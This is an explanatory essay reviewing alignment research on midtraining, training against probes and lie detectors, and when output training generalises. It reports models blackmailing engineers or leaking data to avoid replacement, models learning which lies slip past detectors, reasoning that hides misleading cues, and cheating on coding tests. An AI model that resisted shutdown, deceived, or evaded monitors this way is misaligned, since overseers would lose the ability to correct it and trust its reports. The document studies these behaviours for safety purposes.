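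A toy experiment shows the effect most clearly. Li and colleagues tested what a model would learn from statements of taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama on documents that attributed these tastes to a preference for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a preference for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers about politics and culture. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

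The more serious test put a model in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations, with no tools and no threat of replacement. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning about the spec, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent.

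The shift was smaller than it looks, because the spec directly discussed self-preservation and fear of termination. The model hadn't seen the email task, but it had read at length about the temptation involved. Enough demonstrations could also make up for missing explanations. Fine-tuning on up to 80,000 conversations with written reasoning brought Qwen3-32B close to zero without any midtraining, though this comparison used only one random seed.

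Li and colleagues also compared adding reasons with adding rules. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules, then added the reasons for each rule to one spec and more detailed rules to another, at equal length. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but reasons were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 percent of cases with the core rules alone, 12 percent with more detailed rules and 2 percent with reasons.

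*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) addresses the same problem at Anthropic, whose models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3 percent. The researchers also used conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios.

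### Documents without demonstrations

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result from midtraining. It compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI midtrained one version on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems face a choice and behave well, and another on the same number of documents in which they behave badly. The third had no midtraining. All three then had training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

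On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences than earlier research had found. On seven chat evaluations, the versions with good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. The bad documents led to better behaviour on one evaluation. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

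The two experiments tested different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's result disappears after reasoning training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, midtraining alone had a much smaller effect than midtraining followed by demonstrations of good behaviour. OpenAI deliberately left out such demonstrations to isolate the effect of the documents. Its documents were also stories and articles about AI systems in general, not an explanation of how this model should behave. OpenAI notes that using other kinds of document, using more of them or introducing them earlier in training might work better.

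### A few examples that disagree

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did include demonstrations, and found that a small number of bad ones could undo the effect. Their model assigns ships to trade routes, and can either follow a seven-clause charter or choose the cheapest crew. They gave copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, 190 million tokens of midtraining on one motive or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

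On new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit model took the profitable option 92 percent of the time. This repeats the cheese result on a larger scale. But when 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, favoured the opposite motive, those figures fell to 13 and 46 percent. The altered charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

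The effect of the 2 percent is less surprising given that the other 98 percent did not distinguish between the motives. The toy model of refusal from earlier behaves the same way. Suppose midtraining leaves it relying mostly on harm, and ordinary fine-tuning would end at the weights (0.8, 0.2). If the data also include one polite harmful request that the model should answer, the only weights that fit all the data are (0, 1), and enough training will reach them from any starting point. Real training data contain mistakes, such as raters rewarding flattery, and those mistakes may be the only examples that distinguish a good motive from a bad one.

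Baines and colleagues also tested whether a general motive would extend to rules that nobody had demonstrated. They fine-tuned models on correct examples of five clauses and tested them on two others, which had appeared only in the midtraining documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a control trained on unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of the two clauses with general descriptions of following them.

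The training algorithm mattered too. In a different Gemma model, midtraining on the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that reasoned in writing often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

### Does training reinforce motives?

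One explanation for the broad effects of output training is that it reinforces the motive behind an output as well as the output itself. This extends the account of emergent misalignment in which fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. The same could happen with any kind of character. *Weird Generalizations and Inductive Backdoors* reports that GPT-4.1, after being fine-tuned to name birds by their 19th-century names, began giving 19th-century opinions on the roles of men and women.

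If this is right, the wording of an answer matters as well as its content. Suppose a model could be imitating either a sincere character, $A$, or one that only performs sincerity, $B$. An ideal reasoner who saw the answer $y$ would update the odds like this:

$$\frac{P(A \mid y)}{P(B \mid y)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(y \mid A)}{P(y \mid B)}$$

Both characters would say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, so just correcting the mistake leaves the odds unchanged. If the answer also includes an explanation that $A$ is three times as likely to write, five such answers multiply the odds in favour of $A$ by 243. Inflated moral language could lower those odds, because an answer that treats a request for help with cheating on a test as a threat to humanity sounds more like $B$. Gradient descent doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the formula shows how text alone could favour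 one motive over another.

The best support comes from the Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Researchers added a line to the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, which changed only what the cheating implied about the model's character. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent.

The cheese experiment also fits the argument, since the documents changed which motive best explained the same statements. The blackmail result is harder to interpret. A model trained to deliberate in its answers will also deliberate during the test, which could stop it from blackmailing anyone even if its motives haven't changed. But Li and colleagues found that midtraining followed by examples without written reasoning did better than examples with reasoning and no midtraining, so practice at deliberating can't fully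 explain the result.

In the ship experiments, models that followed five clauses of a charter often broke the other two, so they seem to have learned the clauses partly as separate rules. This counts against a simple version of the argument, which implies that they would follow all seven because following five is good evidence of a character who follows the charter. Some models also reasoned about the charter and then chose the cheapest crew, which shows that a model can write out good reasons without acting on them. Selecting training text that seems sincere could therefore teach a model to sound sincere without acting on what it says.

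### Text in place of an internal target

These results make the distinction between training outputs and training internal states less clear. The argument for training internal states was that it could add information about which of several possible rules the trainer intends. A document that explains a preference for certain cheeses by their price adds the same kind of information, and the model can learn it through an ordinary loss on text. If the motive argument is right, training on well-chosen text is also a way of shaping internal states.

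An internal loss might still have an advantage when the fine-tuning data contain mistakes. Midtraining happens before fine-tuning, so a few contradictory examples can undo its effects, whereas an internal loss can keep acting throughout fine-tuning. But a trainer might get the same advantage without an internal loss by continuing to mix the explanatory documents into the fine-tuning data.

The cheese experiment would be a good way to test this. An experimenter could use contrasting descriptions of affordable and expensive things to find a direction in the model's internal states, then add a loss along that direction to the cheese fine-tuning. Other copies of the model would train on the same descriptions, either as midtraining documents or as part of the fine-tuning data. The experimenter would then add a few examples in which the model prefers an expensive cheese, to see which method best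 preserves the intended value.

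## What happens when an internal measure becomes the target?

Suppose a trainer penalises the internal states that a probe links to agreeing with a mistaken user. The penalty can fall because the model stops agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or because it still agrees but with internal states that the probe no longer recognises. The trainer sees the same loss in both cases, and in the second can no longer use the probe to detect the problem.

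The main objection to training on internal states is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. This has happened in some experiments and not in others, apparently depending on the details of the training.

### Fixed and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found both with a single method. The researchers started from models that complied with harmful requests, either because someone had removed their refusals or because they had never learned to refuse. At each step the model wrote some answers, and a probe gave the state $h_t$ at each of their tokens a score $z(h_t)$, which was above zero if the state looked harmful. With one probe, the loss was

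$$L = \operatorname*{mean}_t\ \max\bigl(0,\ 1 + z(h_t)\bigr) + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower. The second keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original model's on ordinary instructions.

When the probe stayed fixed, the first term fell to zero but the models went on complying. Their harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never dropped below 0.40. When the researchers kept refitting the probe as the models changed, the score fell much further.

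Updated probes also made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 more honest. The probes learned from examples of models lying when instructed to, but the effect carried over to lying under pressure, which the MASK benchmark tests. Honesty on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, with no loss of general ability. However, the researchers didn't train a model on outputs for comparison.

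Probe training was compared with DPO on harmful requests, using the same pairs of answers and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It gave a better balance of safety and general ability when data were scarce, and about the same balance with 5,000 pairs. But a low harmfulness score didn't mean the answers were good. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of the selected models' answers, and many of the other answers were broken text.

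After training, the researchers fitted new probes from scratch and measured their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random bad example above a random good one. For dishonesty, AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, against 0.99 before training, and for harmfulness it also stayed close to its original level. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the probes on labelled examples from the same source as the probes' training data. The result shows that the model still represents the difference between honest and dishonest text, but is weaker evidence that a probe would catch the lies the trained model still tells.

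### Scoring states or scoring text

The probe in this experiment was part of the loss, so gradient descent could calculate how each weight affected the probe's score. For an answer $y$, the update depends on

$$\nabla_\theta\, z\bigl(h_\theta(y)\bigr)$$

and it can lower the score by changing the states that accompany the same words. In reinforcement learning, the detector's verdict instead becomes part of a reward $R(y)$, and the usual update follows

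$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The reward only scales how much more or less likely the answer becomes. The formula doesn't directly favour writing the same answer with different internal states, though training can still favour answers that the detector misses.

Several of the more encouraging experiments use a detector in this indirect way, which may make them safer but also makes them more like ordinary output training.

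### Lie detectors for raters

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector only to help label the training data. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

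The experiment simulated cheap raters, who prefer a lie to the truth if they don't know it is a lie, and expensive raters, who review whatever the detector flags. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of the model, usually Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and was trained on 5 percent of the examples. The simulated preferences scored an undetected lie 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

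If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, lying at random earns an average of

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

which is less than the truth earns once the detector catches more than a third of lies. A model that couldn't tell which lies would succeed should therefore become honest even with a fairly poor detector. That isn't what happened with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the better ones. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of the lies in the data, the trained models lied in more than 85 percent of their answers. Training had evidently taught them which lies got through.

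The result changed when the detector caught more than 80 percent of lies, with the models lying less than 25 percent of the time. A trainer can raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold for flagging an answer, but this also produces more false alarms.

Off-policy training, in which the model learns from existing answers instead of its own, also made honesty more likely. When Cundy and Gleave trained models this way using DPO, the models lied in under 25 percent of answers at realistic detection rates. DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers per question, so the model has less opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses.

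The third condition was strong regularisation, meaning a large GRPO penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, increasing this penalty reduced lying from 95 percent to about 25 percent. This worked because the reference model was mostly honest. If it had been dishonest, the penalty would presumably have preserved its dishonesty. Cundy and Gleave question whether a penalty this strong is practical for the largest models, since developers now train reasoning models with much weaker ones.

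The detector read only the original model's states, and only while the experimenters labelled the data. The DPO loss and the GRPO reward then depended on text alone. So these models became honest because of better labels, and a text-based detector could in principle have supplied the same labels.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. With the detector set to catch 99 percent of the lies in the data, undetected lies made up 34 percent of the smallest model's answers after training and 14 percent of the largest model's. Qwen models showed the same trend. Larger models' internal states separated lies from honest answers more cleanly, and this seems to have outweighed any advantage they had in exploiting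 the raters' blind spots.

If the detector had still caught 99 percent of lies after training, at most 1 percent of answers could have been undetected lies, so even 14 percent is a lot. The remaining lies were apparently much harder to detect than those in the original data.

The method became impractical when the detector's training data didn't match the data used to train the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried detectors trained on two other honesty datasets, set to catch 90 percent of lies. These kept undetected deception as low as the matched detector did, but they flagged far more honest answers:

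| Model | Honest answers flagged, matched detector | Honest answers flagged, transferred detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

The expensive raters would have to review at least 430 of every 1,000 honest answers from the Qwen model, instead of 19. A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on text by other models and then applied to the model's own answers. At a high detection rate, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

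A simpler version of the method rejects flagged answers without review. It worked almost as well as the full version when false alarms were rare, but with the transferred Qwen detectors it would penalise about half of all honest answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is somewhat artificial. Anyone can spot the lies by comparing the answer with the facts in the prompt, so a monitor that reads the text would do better than a probe. An internal measure is more useful when the text doesn't reveal the lie, but neither study tested that case.

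### Toxicity and hallucination

Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared labels from internal states with labels from text in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then paired the least and most toxic reply to each comment. A text classifier chose the pairs for one version of the model, and a single probe or a group of ten probes chose them for the others. They then trained each version on its pairs with ordinary DPO. Before training, 23 percent of replies were toxic.

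| Source of the labels | Toxic replies after training | AUC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

The classifier's lead in reducing toxicity means little. The test had only 100 prompts, and it favoured the model trained on the classifier's labels by using the same classifier to identify toxic replies.

The last column shows a more surprising result. Toxicity became harder to read from the model's internal states after training on the text classifier's judgements than after training on a probe's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on pairs chosen by a probe encourages the model to preserve the distinction that the probe reads. That is plausible, but each result comes from a single training run. The results also don't show whether the models trained on the probes' labels stopped reasoning in toxic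 ways or still did so while writing harmless replies.

They also put a fixed probe directly into the loss while fine-tuning on toxic comments. The share of toxic replies rose from 22 to 38 percent without the probe and to 35 percent with it, a difference too small to count as an improvement with 100 prompts. New probes could still detect toxicity well afterwards, so the fixed probe didn't do much harm either.

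*Features as Rewards* applied the idea to hallucinations, the false claims that models state as fact. It comes from Goodfire, which sells this technology and so has a financial interest in the result. Probes flag doubtful claims as the model writes, and the model corrects or withdraws them. Other probes grade these corrections, and the grades become the reward for reinforcement learning.

On 999 new prompts, this reduced hallucinations in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma by 58 percent. That figure is for the whole system, which also generates up to 32 possible corrections and uses the probes to choose among them. Only about 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before correction. The same monitoring and corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31 percent in the original model, without the training.

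The reward probes read the states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so training can affect those states only by changing the text. After training, the probes still worked as monitors, including on the trained model's own states, and standard benchmarks showed no loss of ability.

A frozen copy always computes the same states for the same text, so the reward depends only on what the model writes, as in output training. This makes the arrangement less useful for testing the hypothesis about generalisation, and the probes are better understood as a cheap reward model. Goodfire trained for about 360 steps at a cost of roughly $2,500. The same money would have bought three to five steps if a language model had checked the claims by searching the web. Goodfire didn't compare the two rewards over equal amounts of training, so we don't know which would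 generalise further.

### Does the measure itself generalise?

A detector used for training has to be accurate on the training examples. How the model behaves elsewhere depends on what training changed, and the honesty result on MASK suggests that training on a narrow measure can have a broad effect. Checking the finished model is harder, because the detector has to work in new situations and on a model that training has altered.

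Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested four current lie detectors for language models. Two were probes on internal states. The third used the probabilities of a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions, and the fourth was a language model that read the written reasoning. When prompts induced models to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the detectors did better on the more capable models.

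On 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie, the same three detectors scored only 0.50 to 0.65. The detector that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had built these models so that their hidden beliefs appeared in their reasoning. The better of the two probes worked well on ordinary models prompted to imitate one kind of trained liar, so its poor performance on the trained models was due to the training rather than the type of lie.

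The detectors became less accurate even though none of this training rewarded the models for fooling a detector. This is a problem for anyone who trains against one detector and keeps another for checking. If the reserved detector failed, that wouldn't show that the model had learned to evade it, and a clean result might just mean that training had made the detector unreliable.

A direction can also look general when it isn't. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five small models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe could tell the two versions' internal states apart almost perfectly, and in four of the models it did nearly as well on exam questions from another dataset. But on reworded versions of the original kind of question,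 the AUC of the honesty direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 (guessing gives 0.5).

It is odd that the direction still worked when the subject changed but failed when the wording changed. One possible reason is that fine-tuning itself leaves a detectable trace in a model's internal states. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these apart almost perfectly too. A probe that relied on such traces could distinguish the versions on any subject without measuring honesty. Zolfaghari found little overlap between the traces and the honesty direction, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Adding the honesty direction to a model's states also had no reliable effect on its honesty, partly because strong steering made the text incoherent.

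These models learned to give wrong answers, which is different from hiding what they know, so the result provides little evidence about strategic deception. But it shows why a good score on a second dataset doesn't establish that a trainer has found an honesty direction. Rewording the questions is an easy further test.

### Output training can hide problems too

Goodhart's law also applies when training targets outputs rather than internal states. Imran and colleagues used BCT to make two models resist misleading cues. In cases where a cue had changed a model's answer, both models mentioned the cue anywhere in their responses much less often after BCT than before. This happened with the cue used in training and, on average, with the five unfamiliar ones.

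When a cue still misled the model, its written reasoning was less likely to mention the cue. A control trained only on plain prompts didn't show this drop, which suggests that the consistency loss caused it. BCT trains the model to copy its answer to the plain prompt. That answer doesn't mention the cue, so the model learns to leave it out.

Rate matching, their reinforcement learning alternative, avoids copying whole responses. Let $p$ be the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present, and $p_0$ the share that happen to give the same answer when it is absent. Each answer to the prompt with the cue earns

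$$r = -(p - p_0)(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If $p$ is 0.40 and $p_0$ is 0.05, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns 0.14. Nothing else about the response affects the reward, so the model can mention the cue without penalty. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce mentions of any unfamiliar cue, although one of the two models did mention the training cue less.

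Imran and colleagues expect ACT, the internal counterpart of BCT, to have the same problem because it also ties the model to its processing of the plain prompt, but they didn't test this. How much of the model's behaviour a loss constrains may matter more than whether it scores states or text.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model against a monitor that is given only the final answer can still make the model's reasoning look safer than it is. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well.

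### Should developers keep interpretability for checking?

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the strictest answer in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model reached it or on the tools they use to find out, because they need those tools to discover misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the same objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

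A hypothetical example shows the benefit of keeping a detector out of training. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 50 of them secretly dishonest, and a detector that flags 90 percent of the dishonest models and none of the honest ones. Discarding the 45 flagged models leaves 55, of which 5, or about 9 percent, are dishonest. The developer could instead train the flagged models until the detector no longer flags them. All 100 models would then pass, so the detector could no longer distinguish the honest ones from the dishonest ones. If the training makes 30 of the 45 honest and only hides the dishonesty of the other 15, then 20 percent of the models that pass are dishonest. Training would have to make about 41 of the 45 honest to match the result of discarding them.

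However, developers cannot always discard a model that the detector flags. A developer with only one, very expensive model has to change something about its training instead. Repeating this until a model passes also selects somewhat for models that the detector misses, although much less than thousands of gradient steps against the detector would.

Neel Nanda (2026), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that the question is at least worth studying. He points out that all alignment training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether internal states are a more dangerous stand-in than outputs. Using internal states might also make some goals easier to specify, such as acting well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching.

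Nanda adds that gradient descent usually takes the easiest path. An internal penalty can therefore work even if the model could evade it, as long as evading it is harder than learning the intended behaviour. Cundy and Gleave's results fit this well. A more sensitive detector left fewer successful lies to learn from, and regularisation penalised moving away from an honest model.

One reply to Nanda's post argues for keeping internal measures out of training so that they can serve as a check. If a model trained on outputs stops misbehaving, people can still examine its reasoning and then its internal states for hidden problems. If training on internal states removes the signs of misbehaviour, there may be nothing left to examine. Nanda answers that interpretability is a collection of techniques, and that breaking one kind of probe may leave others intact. Nanda also doubts that current tools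 are good enough to serve as a final check. The results from Cooney and colleagues support that doubt, but they also weaken the case for training on the same tools.

Nanda worried more about probes that the trainer keeps refitting than about fixed ones, expecting repeated refitting to eventually produce models that nobody could probe. In the later experiment with both kinds, however, fixed probes failed to change the behaviour, while refitted probes changed it and left it about as detectable as before. That experiment used models of up to 14 billion parameters, small adapters and a penalty for drifting from the original model, so Nanda could still be right about longer or stronger training.

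*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) proposes a compromise of training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation. This works only if the reserved measures don't fail along with the ones used in training. Wehner and Fritz provide a little evidence on this. Their probes came from separate samples and pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine of 0.25. After DPO on one probe's labels, probes not used in training still had an AUC of 0.938. But these were all linear probes for the same trait at the same layer. A different kind of tool would be a better reserve, though researchers know much less about whether different kinds of tools fail together.

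Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the objection for language models but defends a different design. Byrnes thinks the human brain already does something similar. Believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, so the brain's reward system must respond to the content of a belief. On this account, the reward puts no direct pressure on beliefs to become unreadable, because the brain learns beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs are still updated according to whether their predictions come true.

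A language model has no such division, since the same weights hold what it represents and what it tends to do. The frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* provides part of the protection, because training can't alter the states that the probes read. But Byrnes later added a correction that also applies to the frozen copy. If the system already has a way of deceiving that doesn't set off the detector, and happens to use it, the reward will reinforce that behaviour.

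## When is training outputs enough?

A trainer can partly judge beforehand whether output training will carry over to new situations. This depends on how deployment differs from training, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could recognise the mistake, and what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

### Deployment resembles training

Suppose tasks that use tools, such as managing someone's email, make up 1 percent of an assistant's training prompts but 20 percent of customers' requests. These tasks are then 20 times as common in deployment as in training, and ordinary chats are slightly less common.

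Write $P(x)$ for the probability of an input $x$ in training, $Q(x)$ for its probability in deployment, and $e(x)$ for the chance that the model responds to it badly. If no input is more than $k$ times as likely in deployment as in training, then $Q(x) \le kP(x)$ for every input. Since $e(x)$ is never negative,

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x)\ \le\ \sum_x kP(x)\,e(x)\ =\ k\sum_x P(x)\,e(x)$$

So the error rate in deployment is at most $k$ times the error rate in training, measured on fresh inputs from the same source, not on examples the model may have memorised. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and $k$ at 20, the limit is 2 percent. The assistant would reach this limit if all its errors were in tool tasks, because it would get 10 percent of those wrong and they make up 20 percent of deployment. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) uses the same multiplication to limit how far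 a language model's predictions are from the true probabilities when the contexts change.

If training contained no tool tasks at all, $P(x)$ is zero for them and no value of $k$ is large enough. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) adds a term to the bound for such inputs. For a single classifier, the bound reduces to $k$ times the training error plus, at worst, the share of deployment inputs that training could never have contained. That share is 20 percent for an assistant trained only on chats, so the bound would still hold if the assistant failed at every tool task.

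Anthropic had a gap like this in the safety training of its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, and the models sometimes chose blackmail when they acted as agents in fictional tests. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap was largely responsible, after also considering whether some part of training had encouraged the behaviour by mistake. They think that where safety training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about how AI systems behave. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

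A model can still do well without a guarantee. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on conversations about beneficial traits that left out health and science, it still improved on health evaluations. Taken literally, the bound would also be useless for language models, because almost no long prompt appears in training. A trainer has to apply it to kinds of input instead, and assume that inputs of one kind are equally hard in training and deployment. But nobody has a good general method for sorting text into kinds, and a model may sort it differently from its trainer, as the effect of the name suggests.

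The proof applies however the model was trained, so an internal loss computed only on chats gives no better guarantee about tool tasks. An internal loss could still help by making unfamiliar inputs produce familiar internal states. Germain and colleagues describe earlier methods that learn a common representation for training and deployment data, and the loss that makes a prompt's internal states similar across ten translations uses much the same idea. If a Swahili request produces the same state as its English version, the model will treat the two alike.

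That works only if inputs with the same state need the same response. Germain and colleagues also review an older bound with three terms: the training error, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and the lowest combined error that any one model of the given type could achieve on both. Merging states reduces the distance, but if it also merges harmful requests with harmless ones, the last term grows. The trainer also needs examples of the new inputs, and could use them for output training too.

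### Mistakes are cheap and people can correct them

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes a setting in which unfamiliar inputs matter much less. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. If users start asking about a new subject, the model may do badly for a while, but their requests become training data and it adapts, so the trainer doesn't have to foresee the change.

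Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, $d$ the number of decisions the model makes before the trainer can retrain it on earlier ones, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than

$$\rho\, d\, \sqrt{T}$$

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and retraining lags 1,000 decisions behind. Leaving out a constant factor, the formula gives $1 million over a million decisions, which is no better than getting all of them wrong. Over a billion decisions, it gives about $32 million, or 3 cents per decision. If a bad decision could cost $1 million, the formula would give about $32 trillion over the same billion decisions.

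Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simpler models with convex losses, where gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but can't prove it. The argument also assumes that the trainer can measure how good each decision was, and that AI systems can't seize resources or corrupt their own training before the trainer retrains them.

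Whether a task is low-stakes depends on how bad the worst mistakes are as well as how often they happen. A model that fails once in a million requests will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. If each failure is a wrong capital city, the company can apologise and add the cases to the training data, but even one failure is too many if it means that an agent erases a hospital's patient records.

A model needs a failure rate of about one in 100 billion to have a 99 percent chance of no failures in a billion independent requests. An experimenter would need about 300 billion tests without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence by testing alone. A typical test of 1,000 requests would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99.9 percent of the time.

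*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict rare failures from small tests. The method measures the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't happened yet, and extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That extends the test by a factor of 100, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion would extend it by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones, so it accounts for the number of requests in deployment but not for kinds of request missing from the test.

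### People can tell good work from bad

A rater can look up the capital of Australia, so training on the rater's judgements will favour the right answer. A long report with an invented reference is harder to judge. If the rater doesn't check the references, a report that only looks well researched gets the same rating as a well-researched one, and training may favour whichever is easier to write.

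A computer can check a program by running tests, but the program can pass weak tests by cheating. To detect cheating during evaluation, researchers can use problems that have no honest solution. OpenAI used coding tasks that demanded impossible running times or impossibly short programs, so any program that passed must have cheated. Passing an ordinary task is not such a clear sign, because an honest program can pass too.

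An automatic grader can fail in the same situations as the model it grades. Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning to select good training responses. This reduced misalignment even less than selecting them with a language model that only checked whether the assistant had avoided the unethical option. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was bad at judging what behaviour was appropriate in these scenarios.

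Training can also make a grader less reliable by changing the answers it has to judge. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that a reward model's average error on the trained model's answers is at most

$$C\sqrt{L}$$

where $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training data. The coefficient $C$ measures how far the new prompts and answers are from those data, and equals 1 if nothing has changed. It is at most the product of one factor for the prompts and another for the answers. If each factor is 2, a reward model with a typical error of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, could misjudge the average answer by 0.2. The bound gives no protection once the model writes answers that the reward model's data could never have contained. A penalty for moving away from the original model therefore also helps keep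 the grader reliable.

Even when the stakes are low, training outputs isn't enough if raters grade them poorly. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Retraining on each piece doesn't help if the raters approve of it.

### The model already behaves well in some contexts

Output training is easier when the model can already produce the right response and only needs to do so on more prompts. For example, BCT trains a model to answer a misleading prompt the same way it answers the plain version.

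Suppose a trainer samples eight answers to a prompt and rewards the best. If the model gives a good answer half the time, the chance that at least one of the eight is good is 99.6 percent. If it gives a good answer once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.08 percent, and training almost never has anything good to reward. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), which studies how pretraining prepares a model for later training, shows that choosing the best of several samples can succeed only if the pretrained model already gives good responses enough probability.

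A trainer can sometimes raise that probability with instructions. Kutasov and colleagues got their better training answers by adding a system prompt that told the model, for example, to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed the prompt before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. Misalignment fell sharply, so the model could already respond this way but didn't by default.

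The context the trainer copies from has to be good, though. Africa and Mani found that consistency training often made sycophancy worse in models that had already learned it.

### The intended concept is the easiest to learn

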